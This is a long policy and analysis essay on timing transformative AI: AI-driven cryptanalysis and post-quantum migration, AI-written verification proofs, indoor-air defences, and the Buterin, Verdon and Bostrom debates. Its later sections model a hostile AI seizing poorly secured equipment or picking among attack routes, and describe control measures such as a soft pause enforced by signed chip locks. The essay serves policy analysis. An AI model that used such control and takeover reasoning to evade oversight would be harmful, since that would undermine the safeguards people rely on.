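They did not name the affected systems. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was blunter and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Tsai (2026) quotes both men in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

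In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new lattice-based replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though Anthropic found no practical way to break them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's alert to that research, but the joint statement has since clarified that the two are unrelated. Otto's argument that organizations need to be able to replace any algorithm quickly still holds, since they can't be sure which one will fail next.

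### A race between discovery and replacement

An attacker who learns how to break a system can do so at once. Defenders have to find every program and device that relies on the system and replace it, including equipment that nobody can update. Their plans range from months to years. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and Google by 2029. An executive order had already moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

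If an open-weight model could repeat the discovery four to seven months after the December announcement, the gap AISI estimates for cyber capability, it would do so between April and July 2027. The two companies might or might not have finished migrating by then, and most federal agencies probably wouldn't have. These dates are rough, because the discoveries came some time before the announcement and skill in hacking differs from skill in mathematics. But even a lead several times as long would not cover a migration that lasts until 2030.

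Replacement also comes too late for some secrets. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a hospital sends a record in 2026 that must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to resist every attack until 2046, even if the hospital installs better encryption in 2027. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because once a bank stops accepting the old kind, forged ones no longer threaten it.

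The episode still gave defenders some advantages. They heard of the danger before any known attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its cryptography and could test the new systems before depending on them. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice on the day it appeared. These companies run so much of the internet that they can protect a very large number of people by updating their own systems.

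That supports the defence premise but fits poorly with Buterin's version of it, which favours protection without central control. Nobody can order the owners of Bitcoin or Ethereum to move their money to safer addresses. Secrecy also helped the defenders, who had a head start because the models were unreleased and the companies kept quiet. Immediate open release would have given attackers access at the same time. But a few companies and governments now know how to weaken systems that everyone else relies on. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so someone who distrusts central authority has good reason to dislike this arrangement, even if it was the safest one available.

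Buterin had warned of something like this on 8 October. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that he was particularly concerned about lattices and told developers to prepare for weaknesses in both old and new systems, but advised owners not to rush to move their funds. He remains fairly optimistic. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reported that he expected AI to erode safety margins without completely breaking existing algorithms. Developers could use longer keys and accept slower performance. He thinks a severe crisis would be a single disruption that leads to stronger protection, and doubts that every defence will fail in turn.

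Cryptography may suit that hope better than most fields, because a hard problem stays hard however clever the attacker becomes. But mathematicians have not proved that the problems behind the new standards are hard. They believe this because many people have tried and failed to solve them, which is weaker evidence once AI can try approaches that people never considered.

### Proofs written by AI

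In software, proof can replace some of this trust. In formal verification, a programmer states a property exactly, for example that a program never reads memory outside the area set aside for it. Someone then writes a proof that the property holds for every possible input, and a simple checking program confirms each step. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof, which makes the method attractive when the author is an AI.

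Buterin relies on this in his reply to people who think AI will make secure software impossible. In a post on 18 May 2026, quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he said he had "a much more optimistic take", and that AI-assisted verification was a major reason. He proposed dividing a system into a small core with proven security and less important parts that run in isolation, where a flaw can do limited damage. In September he defended the same optimism against Liron Shapira, who gave a 50% chance that AI would cause Bitcoin to lose more than half its value within two years. Buterin took the opposite side and said that about 90% of his wealth was already exposed to it, according to Crowdfund Insider. Ten days later, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (Singh, 2026) reported that he had rejected the idea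 that AI hacking meant doomsday for computer security.

The best evidence for him came in October. Until recently, verifying an ordinary program took experts years, so almost nobody did it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. They also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library. A program can check the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read.

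People still have to decide what to prove about a program. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that neither programs nor the specifications for verifying them ever capture exactly what people want. A hospital's software might handle memory perfectly and still show a patient's file to the wrong doctor, because nobody wrote down who was allowed to see it. Saxe adds that modern programs depend on other organizations' systems, and developers can't inspect the code of those systems, so a complete proof would need dangerous simplifications.

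The cryptographic discoveries add another limit. A proof can show that a program correctly carries out an elliptic-curve signature, but if the curve itself is weak, an attacker can still forge signatures even when the program has no bugs. Buterin's verified core would then have to be replaced along with everything else. Proofs are probably the strongest defence AI has yet produced for software, provided people choose the right properties to prove and keep track of the assumptions.

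Many organizations are far from using them. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The signatories also said that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They considered hospitals and water plants, which often have old equipment and few security staff, among the most exposed.

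### Clean air in practice

Progress on biological defence has been slower. Germicidal ultraviolet light is an old technology that damages viruses and bacteria in the air. Conventional lamps can harm eyes and skin, so installers aim them at the upper part of a room. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the skin, so they may be safe to shine on people, although they produce some ozone.

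The lamps kill germs in a laboratory, but their effect on an epidemic depends on where people catch the disease. In the early 1940s, classrooms near Philadelphia with ultraviolet lamps had much less measles than those without. Later trials in other schools found little benefit, perhaps because the children also infected one another on the bus. An attacker's pathogen would likewise spread in any homes, buses and shops that lacked protection.

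Engineers have had a target for clean indoor air since 2023, when ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241. It sets how much clean air a space needs when the risk of infection is high, and filters, ultraviolet light and outdoor air can all contribute. A classroom needs 20 litres per second for each person. With 25 people in a room of 200 cubic metres, this replaces the air about nine times an hour, and an infectious particle stays in the air for about seven minutes on average. Buterin hopes for about one minute, which would take roughly 60 air changes an hour.

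A classroom that met Standard 241 would be far safer than one where particles linger for an hour, but the standard sets no deadline for schools or offices to comply, and someone has to buy and maintain the equipment for each building. The move to new cryptography, by contrast, has a federal deadline, and large companies can make much of the change through software updates.

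## What changes if advanced AI arrives sooner or later

Defences take time to build, so the arrival date of advanced AI matters to anyone who relies on them. To see how much each premise depends on that date, suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2045 instead of the end of 2028 and nothing else changes. AI still improves at the same speed once it does much of the research, the leader is the same distance ahead, and developers train their models in the same way. If the estimate of risk should change anyway, the premise behind it depends on the date.

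### Selection over more rounds

The selection premise, as its supporters state it, does not specify when advanced AI will arrive. If markets favour AI whose effects are good, they do so whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045. A later arrival gives selection longer to work, but that helps only if selection does favour such AI.

In the earlier example, a safe and an unsafe type of AI start out equally common, and the fitter one leaves 20% more copies in each round. If a round takes a year and the safe type is fitter, its share rises from 50% to 59% by the end of 2028 and to 97% by the end of 2045. If the unsafe type is fitter, the safe share falls to 41% and then 3% by the same dates. On these assumptions, Verdon should find the later date more reassuring and Hendrycks more worrying.

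Verdon could reply that each round of selection lasts one generation of models, however many months that takes. If superintelligence is ten generations away, there will be ten rounds whether they take two years or nineteen, so the date doesn't matter. This is reasonable for faults that customers notice at once. But rare failures take time to appear, and courts don't work faster when companies release models more often. A later date therefore helps most if much of the selection happens through rules and lawsuits, as Boudry and Friederich think it does.

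### Why AI might come late

The balance premise depends mainly on takeoff speed and how far ahead the leader is. If both stay the same, the leader has the same advantage in 2045 as in 2028, so the arrival date matters only because of what changes in the meantime.

Some of those changes might help. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 200-fold advantage over Huawei in the computing power of the chips it produces to halve by 2028. If it kept halving every two years, it would disappear around 2041. This extrapolates very far from two estimates, but it shows how a balance between the United States and China could be more plausible in 2045 than in 2028.

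Other changes might hurt, depending on why AI came late, so a late date alone is not a reason to trust the balance more. If the delay came from a missing idea, factories would keep making chips while researchers looked for it. If the world's stock of chips doubled every two years, the developer who found the idea in 2045 could have about 360 times as much hardware to run it on as in 2028, and progress might then be very sudden. If AI came late because it needed that much hardware, there would be no surplus and progress might be gradual.

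### A rollout of defences

The defence premise depends directly on when advanced AI arrives. As an illustration, suppose that after t years defences cover a share 1 − e^(−t/5) of what needs protecting, so coverage grows quickly at first and then slows as only the difficult cases remain. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the new defences, which is close to Buterin's estimate, and that it shrinks in proportion to the share still unprotected. Nobody has measured how fast coverage would grow or how much it would reduce the risk.

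In the last column of the table, the attacker is more flexible. A hostile AI has three independent routes, each open with probability e^(−t/5), and needs only one to be open.

| Years of building defences | Share protected | Risk if it falls in proportion | Risk if any one of three routes is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (end of 2028) | 33% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 55% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
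| 19 (end of 2045) | 98% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Delaying advanced AI's arrival from 2028 to 2045 divides the risk by about 30 in the simple version and by about 15 in the other. When the attacker can choose a route, early defences do little because the attacker goes around them. In that case, the second four years of delay lower the risk by 3.4 percentage points, twice as much as the first four.

Both versions assume that every danger has a defence that somebody will eventually build. If two of the ten percentage points came from inventions that no defence can stop, waiting could never reduce the risk below 2%. Attackers might also find new methods of attack in the extra years. Still, anyone who accepts the assumption about defences should think AI more dangerous if it comes soon. Buterin reasons this way, since he lowered his estimate in 2024 after a year of slower progress.

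### Eight years or four

Buterin and Verdon argued about the speed of AI in their March 2026 debate. A month earlier, Buterin had written that developing AGI should be about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Erdscribe. Coinspeaker described the post as a warning against the unchecked speed of AGI development.

Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, also took part in the debate, which lasted about an hour and 38 minutes. According to a16z crypto's chapter list, they spent most of the first hour on thermodynamics, open-source software and hardware, and their central disagreement. They then discussed whether to slow AI down for about eight minutes, before turning to autonomous agents and to cryptography as a way for people and AI systems to trust one another. The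 firm re-released the recording on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

Buterin said he does not oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four. Coinlive reports that he considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable. He also doubted that humanity can really choose the eight-year path. He wanted more time partly because computing power alone cannot speed up a path that takes people's involvement and circumstances seriously. He pointed out that some Americans are building advanced technology while others in the same city struggle with homelessness, and called this "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

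The rollout illustration shows how someone can support a delay of four more years but not one of four hundred. In the simple version, waiting from year 4 to year 8 lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, while waiting from year 20 to year 24 lowers it by only 0.1. After the first few decades, further delay adds almost no safety, and over four hundred years everyone now alive would die without seeing any good AI might have done.

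Verdon replied that competition spreads power better than restraint does. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, he argued that slowing down to build safeguards could create danger, because less scrupulous developers might pull ahead. The article also reports that he and other accelerationists complain that decentralized organizations are too slow. AI can change a great deal in the weeks a blockchain community may need just to gather enough votes for a decision.

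Verdon developed the argument on Manifold in July, saying that people must "accelerate or die". Hsu suggested that if half the world slowed down, the other half would dominate it, so a slowdown would have to include even Singapore. Verdon agreed, and said that enforcing it would mean controlling all computing power and every person in a basement, and banning whole branches of knowledge. He proposes countering harmful AI with better AI, which would strengthen computer systems and human biology against attack.

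This is a strong objection to one developer stopping alone. A company with a six-month lead that stopped for four years would end up three and a half years behind, and its rivals would be about 11 times as capable if capability doubled every year. But Buterin was comparing two dates for AGI's arrival anywhere in the world. AGI might take eight years because the research is difficult, and then nobody would gain by cheating. Verdon's argument is about whether people can choose the later date, which Buterin also doubts. It doesn't show that the earlier date would be equally safe. Verdon's remedy also takes time, because somebody has to install the better defences that AI designs.

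### Liability first

In *d/acc*, Buterin asks which rules he would support in the least convenient case, where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He starts with two reasons to be cautious about regulation. The first is that lawmakers tend to write rules for current technology. California's SB-1047, the main American proposal of 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a model close to the best of its time for about $6 million. The second reason is that governments usually exempt their own militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

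He therefore prefers liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible and doesn't require lawmakers to guess what AI will look like in ten years. He would begin with users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would demand tools that stay under human direction. But a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that run AI as a service and the developers who build it.

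His most original suggestion is to make people liable for equipment they own or operate if an AI takes it over in the course of causing a catastrophe. The owner of a badly secured data centre or biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it in advance. In the illustration, if such a law doubled the pace at which people built defences, in four years they would protect 80% of what needs protecting instead of 55%.

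The law could be hard on hospitals and small towns with little money for security, and Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere. It would also work slowly, because legislatures would have to pass it, insurers would have to set premiums, and owners would have to buy and install better protection. All of that could happen well before 2045, but very little of it would happen by the end of 2028.

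### Then a pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He calls such a cut a soft pause. Governments could prepare for one by registering AI hardware and checking where it is.

His more advanced version would put a trusted chip in all industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

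Buterin contrasts this with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force limits on China. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. But if every large site lost 95% of its capacity, SpaceX's Colossus 2 would still be about 15 times as large as Huawei's Horinger. A soft pause could therefore slow a takeoff without changing who leads, which is more helpful if the balance between developers is good than if one is already far ahead.

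The locks would take years to spread, because old chips would not have them. If every new chip had a lock from today and the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, 75% of the stock would be lockable after two years, 90% by early 2030 and 99% by mid-2033. A soft pause based on these chips might be ready for AI that arrives in eight years, but barely ready for AI that arrives in four.

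One critic on X called the idea naive unless armies enforced it. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. His design answers part of Verdon's worry about secret cheating, because a government could not quietly exempt its own machines if they used the same chips as everyone else's. A government could still make chips without the lock, so Buterin would add random inspections.

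Verdon wants something close to the opposite. He told Manifold that people need a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, after the American right to bear arms, so that no central party can control what everyone else can run. Buterin's three bodies could not favour some users over others, but any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature, deliberately or by mistake. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 79%. A grace period would make accidents much rarer, but it would also delay a real pause.

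### The cost of waiting

Andreessen says that slowing AI will cause deaths, but he has not calculated how many deaths faster AI might cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to weigh the two in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

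His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also counts the thousandth year of life as worth as much to a person as the next one. Bostrom relaxes this assumption later in the paper, using a degree of risk aversion taken from health research, which on its own lowers the limit only to about 93%. With much stronger risk aversion, where doubling a lifespan makes it only 15%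 more valuable, the limit would be about 51%.

Bostrom finds that when people can wait for AI to become safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait has little benefit if safety improves very fast, since a short one is enough, or very slowly, since waiting then barely reduces the risk.

By his approach, the lives lost and saved are close in number for Buterin's choice between four years and eight. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 250 million people would die ordinary deaths in the four extra years. In the rollout illustration, the same delay lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which would save about 200 million lives on average if a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. With the flexible attacker, it would save about 270 million. If superintelligence could prevent only half of ordinary deaths,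 the delay would lead to 125 million preventable deaths, fewer than the number of lives it would save in either version.

In these totals, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He stresses in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but set it aside because the text was already long.

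That choice greatly affects how long it makes sense to wait. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers add during that year. In the rollout illustration, the first year of waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 8.2%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so someone who cared only about living longer would not wait. If the risk started at 20%, the same person would wait about three years. But humanity's chance of dying out from other causes is far lower than one person's chance of dying. If it were 0.1% a year, someone who cared about the survival of the species would wait about 15 years, even with the risk starting at 10%.

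People building AI may therefore want to launch it sooner than is best for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion. It suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might not always help, because they could lead such people to launch earlier.

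Some people who might gain from an early launch don't want one. Bostrom expects older people to prefer earlier dates because they have less time to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Fear for his own life makes him prefer a later launch because he thinks the danger is high and near.

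Bostrom also lists ways a pause could increase the danger. Developers might move to countries with less oversight. An exemption for national security might push the work into the armed forces. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures are meant to prevent this. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and then cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ended. If the world's stock of AI hardware kept doubling every year, it would quadruple during a two-year pause. A pause that came too early might also leave people unwilling to try again when they needed one.

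These are good arguments against a careless pause, but Bostrom says they do not settle what governments should do. He favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Buterin also wants to save a pause for a critical moment. They differ more about how long it should take to reach that point. Buterin would prefer eight years to four, while in Bostrom's calculations getting there sooner is often better.

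### When AI speeds up defence

The rollout illustration assumes that defenders build protection at a fixed pace each year, but they can use AI too. If AI doubled the amount of protection they could build in a year, they would reach 80% coverage in four years instead of eight. The same progress that brought superintelligence closer would then help people prepare for it, so an early arrival would not have to mean weaker defences.

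Buterin accepts much of this. In *d/acc* he says present AI can help build other technologies and writing software became significantly easier over two years. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries are stronger evidence of this.

However, AI does not speed up every kind of defence equally. For example, half of the protection people need might be software, which they can now build four times as fast, and the other half might be air filters, clinical trials and replacement equipment, which still take as long as before. After four years they would have 96% of the software and 55% of the rest. The average is about 75%, not far below the 80% they would have had after eight years without AI. But an attacker who can choose a target will choose the half that has not sped up, where only 55% of the protection is in place.

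In 2026, AI found weaknesses in cryptography much faster than organizations could replace the affected systems. Bostrom describes a similar delay in medicine, where a new treatment must pass through trials and then reach people around the world. If AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up testing and deploying defenses, faster progress leaves defenders worse off, even though they develop defenses faster than before.

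The most useful period is probably the time between AI becoming good enough to help defenders and becoming strong enough to overpower them. Its length depends more on takeoff speed than on when AI arrives. Bostrom assumes that safety research would advance very rapidly for some weeks or months after AGI first became possible, because researchers could test the real system and use it in their work. He expects fast progress for perhaps another year, then much slower progress as the easier problems run out. He would therefore place a short pause once AGI is possible, not earlier. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in a few weeks, researchers would get most of this benefit only if they could stop its progress in time.

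Buterin's soft pause would give defenders more time but much less AI to work with. Cutting computing power by 90–99% would also cut the AI they use to repair software or design vaccines, and the signatures could not exempt their machines. They would have to rely on consumer hardware and whatever capacity remained. The pause would suit work that depends on people and equipment, such as fitting air filters, better than work that depends on AI.

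How hard people work may matter more than how many years they have. Buterin thinks that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Taken literally, this means that the 17 years from 2028 to 2045, if spent complacently, would be worth about two months of urgent work, so the later date would hardly lower the risk. The neglect of cheap measures against disease after COVID shows that complacency is a realistic possibility. But Anthropic and OpenAI set themselves earlier deadlines for replacing their cryptography, which suggests that a specific warning can make people use their time much better.
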